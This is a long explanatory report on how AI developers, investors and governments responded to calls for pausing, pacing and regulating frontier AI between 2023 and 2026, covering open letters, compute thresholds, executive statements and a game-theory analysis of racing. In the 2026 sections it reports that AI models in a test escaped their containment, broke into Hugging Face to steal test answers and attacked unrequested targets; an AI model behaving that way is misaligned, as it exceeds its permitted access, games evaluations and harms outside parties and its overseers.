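# How AI companies, investors and governments responded to calls for slower AI development and for regulation, 2023 to 2025

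## The calls for slower development and for rules, and who had to answer

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers, campaign groups and some legislators asked the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to stop or slow their work, and asked governments to regulate it. The companies, their investors and the governments answered in speeches, testimony, lobbying papers, votes, donations and business decisions. The answers often differed from one form to another, and several changed over the three years.

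The dispute centres on a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. From 2023 to 2025 the main ones were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Training is the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to fit a huge body of data. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The first prominent call for a halt is dated eight days later.

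### Three calls

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Institute is a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, laboratories would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, while continuing work on existing systems. By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures.

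The open letter also had two gaps, which Kahn (2023) pointed out on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. It did not define a model's "power", and it gave no method for verifying that a laboratory had paused. The Institute partly closed the first gap two days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where it proposed using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power, so that a pause could cover every run above some size. It still gave no procedure for checking compliance, and it conceded that the wider reforms it wanted would take longer than six months.

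Those wider reforms matter more for what followed than the letter's title suggests. The Institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, audits and certificates, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Its brief for legislators, *Policymaking In The Pause*, developed several of these into recommendations. A company could therefore reject the pause and still agree with much of the letter. The Institute quoted OpenAI's recent statement that at some point it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit how fast their computing power grew, and said that point had arrived.

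By contrast, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence. Its *Statement on AI Risk* begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement calls for no pause, law or deadline, so signing it committed nobody to any particular measure, which helps to explain who signed. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, dated 30 May 2023, the signatories included the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with executives from Microsoft and Google, but no leaders from Meta.

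On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The Institute reported in its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, that nearly 65,000 people had signed within the month. They ranged politically from Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

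The prohibition is harsher than the 2023 pause because it has no end date, but narrower because it covers only systems beyond any that companies had then built. It is unclear exactly which systems would count as superintelligence. The preamble to the statement describes it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Institute's web copy of its launch announcement, sets a lower bar, requiring this on only "most" cognitive tasks. In the same announcement, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, insisted that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a fair account of the first condition but not of the second, which would make even a perfectly safe system wait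 for public consent.

### What a company could accept or refuse

The possible demands range from a complete halt in development to a promise to stop under certain conditions. A pause stops the training of models above a stated capability or size, either for a set time or until some condition is met. A milder version makes the halt depend on test results. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, proposes that all frontier developers stop certain work once safety tests reveal sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A conditional pause commitment is a single company's promise to stop training or release if its own model reaches a stated danger level before safeguards are ready.

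A slowdown, or pacing, means deliberately developing more capable models more slowly, without stopping. The leading companies were late to support a slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Amodei called for an immediate slowdown in September 2026 and Altman agreed. Both had spent the previous years building models faster. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a mechanism that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested two months later. Companies would adopt common limits on measured model strength, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to an agreed standard.

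Licensing means that a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases certain models. Contact with officials before a launch is not in itself licensing, though the word is often used that way. A US executive order of 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to their strongest models, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* classes it as short of licensing. It falls short because participation is voluntary and release does not depend on approval, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

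Under liability rules, a company can train and release models without approval but must pay if they do harm. A transparency rule also requires no approval, but the company must publish its safety plans or report incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 is the best-known American example. The weakest measure is a voluntary commitment, a public promise to a government with no legal penalty for breaking it. This ranking is rough, since liability with very large damages could deter a company more than a licence that an agency grants routinely.

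A company can accept some of these demands and refuse others without contradicting itself. If its leaders think that future models could kill everyone, and that a rival will build those models if they do not, they can sign the Statement on AI Risk, refuse to pause alone, favour a licence that also binds the rival, and oppose a liability bill because they cannot predict how courts will interpret it. But a firm that wanted licences in order to keep out smaller competitors could take the same positions, so consistency does not prove sincerity. Policy that serves an industry against the public interest because of the industry's influence is called regulatory capture, and suspicion of it arose at once. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote on Twitter, in remarks that Kahn collected, that the pause letter would probably benefit the very companies it was meant to restrain. A company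 would be inconsistent if, for example, it asked for a rule in general and then fought that same rule once a legislator had drafted it, with no objection to the drafting that would explain the change.

"Moratorium" has two nearly opposite meanings in the debate. In the 2023 letter, it meant a government-ordered halt to the training of large models. In the US Congress in 2025, it meant a ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, which would have lasted ten years in the version that passed the House of Representatives. This ban would have restricted state legislators rather than developers, so anyone who wanted AI development to stop had good reason to oppose it. The broader term is pre-emption, which means federal law or policy that overrides state law on the same matter. Pre-emption can come with a federal rule at least as strict as the state laws it displaces, whereas a moratorium alone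 puts nothing in their place.

### Drawing the line by computation

Pauses, licences and reporting duties must specify which models they cover. They usually do this with a training-compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a rule applies. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Companies training a model above that threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour (Federal Register, 2023). The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

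According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one A100, a common Nvidia AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take roughly 530,000 chip-weeks, so 10,000 chips would need about a year to reach the threshold, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at their rated speed. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, but imposes heavier duties above it. Providers must test their models, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A threshold only determines which models a rule covers, so a legislature could require a reporting form for models above 10^26 operations or ban them entirely.

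Computation is a practical yardstick because a developer can estimate it before training starts, it costs little to calculate, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. A computation threshold also mostly exempts small firms, which cannot afford training runs large enough to reach it. But computation is a crude measure of danger, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and improvements made after the main training run can have the same effect as a five- to twentyfold increase in computation. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using thresholds as a first filter, and closer tests of each model to decide which safeguards it needs.

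Later figures support this caution. When Biden signed the order, its threshold of 10^26 operations was above any model then in existence, according to a commentary in Lawfare. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Yet Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than the 10^26 operations of the American threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation.

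### The actors

Every call was addressed directly to the frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced of them together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Chip and cloud companies supply both these developers and the rest of the industry. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the data centres. A pause in training would reduce these suppliers' sales. The categories of developers, suppliers and investors overlap, since Google develops frontier models, rents out computers and owns part of Anthropic, while Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

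Andreessen Horowitz was the most vocal in this dispute among venture investors, who buy shares in young companies. Its partners have backed many AI start-ups and defended open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress lobby for their member companies and sometimes take positions that no member will take in its own name.

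In the United States, the president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but the next president can cancel it. Congress can pass lasting law but passed no general AI statute in these years. Most legislative activity was in the states, especially California, where most of the developers were based, and New York. The European Union adopted the AI Act, which binds any company that sells into its market, wherever it is based. The United Kingdom wrote no comparable law, but it convened the first international AI safety summit and set up a public institute to test models. China regulated public chatbots early, and Heim and Koessler note that an early draft of a general Chinese AI law used training computation as one criterion for "critical" systems. In Western debates, though, people mostly cited China as a rival that would not stop developing AI.

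### Main events, March 2023 to December 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute dates its letter calling for a six-month pause |
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman proposes licensing to a US Senate subcommittee |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the Statement on AI Risk |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
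| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's Senate Bill 1047 |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a state-law moratorium from a budget bill |
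| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs Senate Bill 53 |
| 22 October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute releases the Statement on Superintelligence |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws |

### Words, requests and conduct

An actor's public statements, private requests to officials and later conduct are separate matters, and each leaves a different kind of record. A chief executive's interview reaches customers, employees and investors together and takes little effort. A lobbying paper identifies the exact clause a company wants changed, but outsiders usually see it only after a leak or a freedom-of-information request, so the available papers are an incomplete sample. American lobbying disclosures list sums of money and the subject, but rarely the position taken. Conduct is the hardest to fake but often the hardest to interpret, because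 a company that delays a model may be worried about safety or may not have finished it. The following sections cover public statements and the arguments in them, then testimony, lobbying papers, letters on bills, votes and money, and finally what companies did and how researchers have interpreted it.

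## Public statements in reply to the calls for a pause

Public statements are easy to make and not binding. They show the position a speaker wants known, which may not reflect what the speaker believes or what their company is doing. But most of the people who responded to the calls for a pause also gave reasons, and it is useful to compare the reasons they gave in 2023 with what they said two or three years later.

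### The first replies, March and April 2023

The companies that could have paused said little at first. *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) collected reactions on 30 March, when OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had hardly responded but academics, investors and lobbyists had already said a lot.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, would not commit to a pause when he spoke on the podcast *Hard Fork* the next day. He said it was "not fully clear to me how you would do something like that today" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). Asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, he replied that this would mean little if other companies carried on, and that he saw no way to pause effectively "without getting governments involved". He liked the spirit of the letter and thought AI too important to leave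 unregulated. The letter had anticipated his objection by proposing a government moratorium as a fallback, but Pichai said only that the matter needed more thought.

Sam Altman replied on 13 April, by video to an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He agreed that developers should move with caution and growing rigour, but he said the letter was missing "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, which he denied: "We are not and won't for some time." The denial made the letter look ill-informed, but it also weakened the case for refusing a pause, because a promise to wait six months would have required little of OpenAI if it had no plans to train a successor to GPT-4 for some time. Altman did not offer one. He added that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised their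 own safety questions. A pause in training larger models would not have affected that work.

Others doubted that anyone could organise a pause. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, told Reuters in early April that asking one particular group to stop would not solve the problem, and wondered whether every country would agree to stop. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the six-month pause because he thought it would simply benefit China. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with industry funding, said much the same in Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, neither endorsed nor condemned the pause. She said people talked of pulling the plug, but "I'm not sure there is a single plug".

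The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, agreed with Pichai that only governments could stop every team from building larger models. Pichai left government action open, but Ng thought it would be worse than the problem, and called it anti-competitive and "awful innovation policy". On 7 April he and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, broadcast a conversation against the pause. LeCun accepted rules for products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research and development, which the letter asked laboratories to suspend.

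Few company leaders stated the commercial motive in public as plainly as Tim Hwang, whose company FiscalNote had just given ChatGPT access to some of its data. He told Meyer that the concerns in the letter were valid, but that it was "somewhat impractical" to tell a whole industry to stop making money.

Some of the letter's opponents were also critical of the companies. The linguist Emily Bender called the letter's claim that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans "unhinged" hype that would help developers sell their products. She wanted policymakers to look instead at how companies use the technology to concentrate power. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor objected that a pause would do nothing about harms that AI was already causing, such as misinformation from careless use, the unpaid use of artists' and writers' work, and leaks of personal data. Although these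 critics rejected the letter, they mostly wanted more regulation of the companies, or different regulation.

### What the people who signed it expected

Most of these replies took the six-month pause literally, though many of the signatories had not. In 2023 two researchers interviewed or surveyed 37 experts who had signed, and found that many neither expected nor advocated a pause and that many were not chiefly worried about human extinction. All of them thought that companies were developing and releasing advanced models too fast, with too little testing of systems that nobody fully understood, and they considered this enough reason to sign.

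Some signatories wanted the letter to make regulators act faster, and others wanted it to correct the public's picture of AI, which they thought swung between miracle and apocalypse. Several sympathised with the developers, blamed the race on market competition, and thought a prominent public call for restraint might give a cautious company an excuse to slow down. No frontier developer publicly used that excuse that spring. Other signatories had expected this because they thought the companies were too ambitious to stop.

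The 37 people interviewed are a tiny share of the tens of thousands who signed, and they may have held more qualified views than those who did not agree to an interview, so we cannot infer what the typical signatory wanted. The interviews do weaken the common rebuttal that a six-month halt was unenforceable. That rebuttal refuted the letter's main demand but did not address these experts' shared complaint that AI development was too hasty. They had no agreed remedy and differed widely on how much regulation would be wise.

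### Why the same leaders signed one statement and not the other

At the end of May 2023, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the Statement on AI Risk, which TIME called the industry leaders' most unified statement yet on existential risk. None of the three had signed the pause letter two months earlier. This looked like a contradiction to many readers, since people who think their product might cause human extinction would seem to have a strong reason to stop making it.

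In "Governance of superintelligence", published on 22 May 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI systems might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much the capability of the most advanced systems grew each year, perhaps through a project set up by governments. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects working below a high capability threshold would be exempt from these controls. They ruled out stopping development altogether, which they thought would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then.

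OpenAI's leaders had thus accepted a collective slowdown in principle three years before the industry took up the word "pacing". They opposed a halt at that moment because they did not think existing models were dangerous enough to justify one. OpenAI had taken a similar position in February 2023, when it wrote of limiting the growth of computing power "at some point", a line that the pause letter quoted back at the company. Neither OpenAI text gave a capability, a test result or a date that would mark the point. A company can hold such a position for years without having to act on it, and outsiders cannot show that the moment has passed.

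The distinction makes the two signatures consistent, but it also benefits a company that is ahead and wants to stay ahead. We cannot tell from public statements alone which consideration mattered more. Altman's proposal for a licensing system, which he made to a Senate subcommittee that month, was more specific. A later section covers it with the rest of the testimony.

### Benefits, rivals and data centres, 2024 and 2025

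Over the next two years the same leaders spoke less about extinction and more about benefits, competition and construction. In February 2023 Altman had written of the risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can do), "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", he predicted massive prosperity and warned that countries would fight wars over AI if too little infrastructure made it scarce. A year later, in "Abundant Intelligence", he wrote that he wanted OpenAI to create "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

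Pichai's remarks shifted in the same direction. On 31 March 2023 he said that AI was "too important an area not to regulate". On 23 July 2024 he explained Google's spending to investors by saying that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting".

Elon Musk's position changed the most. In March 2023 he and the other signatories of an open letter asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Later that year he launched xAI to compete with the companies he had asked to pause. When he presented a new xAI model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

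Amodei's response was more mixed. He signed the extinction statement, and in October 2024 he published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay about the diseases AI might cure and the poverty it might end, in which he argued that most people underestimated both the benefits and the risks. In January 2025 he called for stricter controls on exports of advanced chips, so that China could not match American developers. He continued to warn about danger, but by then he was presenting the American lead as a safety measure in its own right, and a pause would have used up that lead.

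These pairs show that the three chief executives changed what they chose to emphasize, but not that they changed their minds. An essay on existential risk and a call with shareholders have different purposes, and a person could sincerely say both things in one week. None of the three withdrew his signature from the Statement on AI Risk.

Amodei (2026) later blamed the change in opinion partly on the campaigners. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top". He said they used language that reminded him of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and he thought a backlash was inevitable. This may be true of some social media posts, but it fits the pause letter less well, since leading computer scientists had signed it. His explanation also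 leaves out the money that his own industry was by then raising on the promise of faster progress.

### Replies to the Statement on Superintelligence

By October 2025 several companies were openly advertising their pursuit of superintelligence, which the new statement sought to prohibit. Mark Zuckerberg had written in July that developing superintelligence was "now in sight". The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* described xAI, OpenAI and Meta as competing to build ever more advanced models, and noted that Meta had named its new research division Meta Superintelligence Labs.

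Some people inside the industry signed, including Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, but the heads of the frontier developers did not. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all endorsed the one-sentence statement of 2023, which called the risk of extinction a global priority, and Musk had endorsed the pause, but none of them would sign a call to make the technology wait for scientific consensus and public consent. They mostly did not reply to the new statement in public, and their reasons are unclear. They may have thought a prohibition unworkable, seen no benefit in arguing publicly with Nobel laureates, or had nothing new to add.

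The clearest objections came from people around the Trump administration. Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI policy until that summer, complained that statements so vague could not become policy and were therefore counterproductive. His criticism of the wording was fair, since the Future of Life Institute itself used differing definitions of superintelligence. Eight days before the statement appeared, David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had made a more hostile argument. He accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which the company denied. Anthropic did not sign the statement or support a ban, so the attack suggests that there was little tolerance in Washington at the time for any talk of restraint.

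### 2026: from wanting a brake to calling for a slower pace

In 2026 the companies' language changed again, this time quickly. Press reports often conflated asking for the means to slow down, saying that development should be slower, and actually slowing down.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, argues that it would be good for the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily ...". Anthropic thought the growing use of its model, Claude, in its own work might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's systems, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the paper warns that counting lines overstates the true gain. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who helped write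 the paper, compared the industry on CNN to a car in which "all I have is a gas pedal" (Quartz 2026).

A pause would require several well-funded developers, in several countries, to stop on the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would have to decide what triggered the pause, what ended it and who settled disputes. If such a system existed, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause when its rivals did. It saw much less value in stopping alone, because that would only change who was ahead. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) ran in Fortune under a headline that the company "urges a global pause", which overstated Anthropic's position.

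Sceptics noticed that Anthropic had filed confidential papers for a stock market listing a week earlier, at a valuation of 965 billion dollars. In February it had also dropped a promise not to train models without adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had said then that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". Outlook Business reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the company wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. Sacks mocked it for warning that AI could end humanity and then racing ahead: "you want the government to save us from... you". These criticisms point to a motive but don't refute the argument. Either a wish to impress investors or real fear could explain why Anthropic published the text, and it may have had both motives.

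The next request came from staff of the leading laboratories, who published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical means and institutions that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and the total soon passed 1,200. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who led safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind.

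That wording includes no request to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi strongly supported the request and read it as a plea to prepare for future coordination, and the policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Nolan that the signatories he knew did not want a pause. Even so, several of the most senior people at these companies signed, a large change from 2023, when the most senior people had stayed off the list. A security breach had helped to change minds. During an internal test, two OpenAI models had escaped the environment meant to contain them and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. A day after the statement appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

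By September the leaders were calling outright for a slower pace. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki as writing that no laboratory had solved monitoring and alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend) well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On 12 September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that, in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

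Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

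Amodei also returned to the 2023 letter and said that a pause "made little sense back then". He argued that the question had always been what to do with the extra time. Models of that period were too weak to deceive or act coherently in the world, he said, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a serious argument, and an extra year in 2023 might well have taught researchers less than an extra year in 2026. But most company leaders gave a different reason at the time. Pichai and Gates had objected that nobody could coordinate a pause, and that difficulty remained, as Amodei acknowledged in his second and third steps. The letter had also proposed using the pause to develop shared, audited safety protocols, which are close to what Amodei was now proposing.

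### Agreement, objection and a one-page accord

Three rivals endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recorded in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz added that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the pause letter. He was returning to an old position after three years of acting against it.

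Agreeing with an essay commits a company to little, and the leaders differed on the details. Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators, and he said pacing would mean that progress remained rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). He thought that OpenAI could start without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), whereas Amodei believed that some of the most useful coordination would need government support. Hassabis had his own plan for a standards body, probably funded by industry.

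Other leaders refused. Zuckerberg wrote that every laboratory already had "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, because it faced heavy liability if its models did harm. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all the laboratories, thought market forces were enough and wanted no new laws. Satya Nadella of Microsoft took a middle position, welcoming deliberate pacing and the idea of embedded evaluators but not wanting "a handful of entities" in charge. Karpf (2026), writing from outside the industry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a similar doubt more sharply. Karpf pointed out that Amodei proposed to slow a race that his own company was winning, and that a critic could believe he was sincere and still not want him to set the speed.

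President Trump dismissed the warnings the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also reported the reply of House Speaker Mike Johnson, who feared that China would overtake the United States and preferred that the companies lead on safety. On 14 September Trump said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

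Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, objected without defending speed. If the unreleased models were as frightening as the companies claimed, he wrote, they should go ahead and slow down, and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If they did not, he would conclude that they had wanted regulatory capture all along, or a stunt before the midterm elections. This is a fair test of sincerity only if slowing down alone would achieve something, and Anthropic had argued in June that it would achieve little because a less careful rival would take the lead. But Sacks's reply showed that companies and government were each looking to the other to act. In 2023 Pichai had said that companies could not pause effectively without governments, and in 2026 the most senior people in government were telling the companies to slow down themselves. Some state legislators,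 starting from the opposite position, also concluded that the companies should act themselves. In a statement published in early September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework at once, with independent verification, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They did not regard the framework as a substitute for law.

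On 29 September the White House responded with a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding", signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord adopted a version of Amodei's first step but left out the slower pace that the step was meant to make verifiable, which is presumably why Meta and Nvidia could sign it too. Amodei's third step was also unsuccessful. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*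 (2026) reported on 2 October that the president had turned down appeals to cooperate with Beijing, although the White House had just taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

There was much more talk of slowing down than evidence that anyone had done so. OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier work after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, who can verify that a company has slowed down but do not make it do so. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched a range of more autonomous products, and Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could make confident safety decisions. At the time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least 30 billion dollars in private funding. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus included a path to a valuation above 2 trillion dollars and a warning to prospective investors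 that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Unlike a warning in an essay, a risk listed in a prospectus protects the company against later lawsuits, so the company has reason to include even dangers it thinks remote.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Five months earlier, his company, Anthropic, had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause and had expected to pause if others did. The two positions are compatible if he meant an open-ended halt, or a pause under the conditions of that November, when no means of verification was in place, but he did not say so. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to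 believe that AI could not be built safely, and he left that judgement to Anthropic.

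## The arguments against slowing down, and how well they hold

Most people who rejected calls for a pause made at least one of five arguments. They said that rivals would gain, that unused computing power would pile up and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, that nobody could enforce a pause, that the evidence of danger was too thin, or that the warnings served companies that wanted protection from competitors. An argument that works against a halt in training may fail against a milder rule, such as requiring companies to publish safety plans.

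Four of the five arguments appear in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay by Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. It came out on 6 June, a week after the Statement on AI Risk. Andreessen wrote that intelligence has produced nearly everything good in modern life, that AI would multiply it, and that developing AI is therefore "a moral obligation". If he is right about the benefits, every month of delay holds back medicines and economic growth, and the people who ask for delay must show that it achieves something worth more.

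### A rival would take the lead

Andreessen thought the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it, and he borrowed his policy from Ronald Reagan: "We win, they lose." Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument more fully in 2024. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, so a country that stopped first would be at its rival's mercy. After the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a path to superintelligence and more than 53 billion dollars of investment. It warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

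This is an argument against one side pausing alone. The 2023 letter asked for a pause that included all the key actors, so opponents also need a reason why two rivals could not stop together. They can find one in game theory. Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to pause. The first number in each cell is what the outcome is worth to A.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
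| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets a payoff of 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and nothing by pausing. A therefore continues whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so in this prisoner's dilemma each gets 2 when a joint pause would have given each 3. Inspection helps only if it exposes cheating early enough for the other side to restart and take away the cheater's gain.

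Now suppose that continuing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, because a system that escaped its developers' control would harm both countries. If B pauses, A does better by pausing too, and a joint pause is stable once each can verify that the other has stopped. A joint race is also stable, since a country whose rival is racing still gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing.

The two cases differ in what A believes about the danger. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster, which makes disaster as bad as letting the rival win. The average value of racing alone drops below 3 when the chance of disaster passes 25 per cent, and reaches 2.5 at 37.5 per cent. But someone who thinks disaster is far worse than defeat, and scores it at minus 20, would give up racing alone at a chance of just over 4 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on how likely a catastrophe is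 and still disagree about racing, if one fears Chinese dominance as much as a loss of control and the other fears a loss of control far more.

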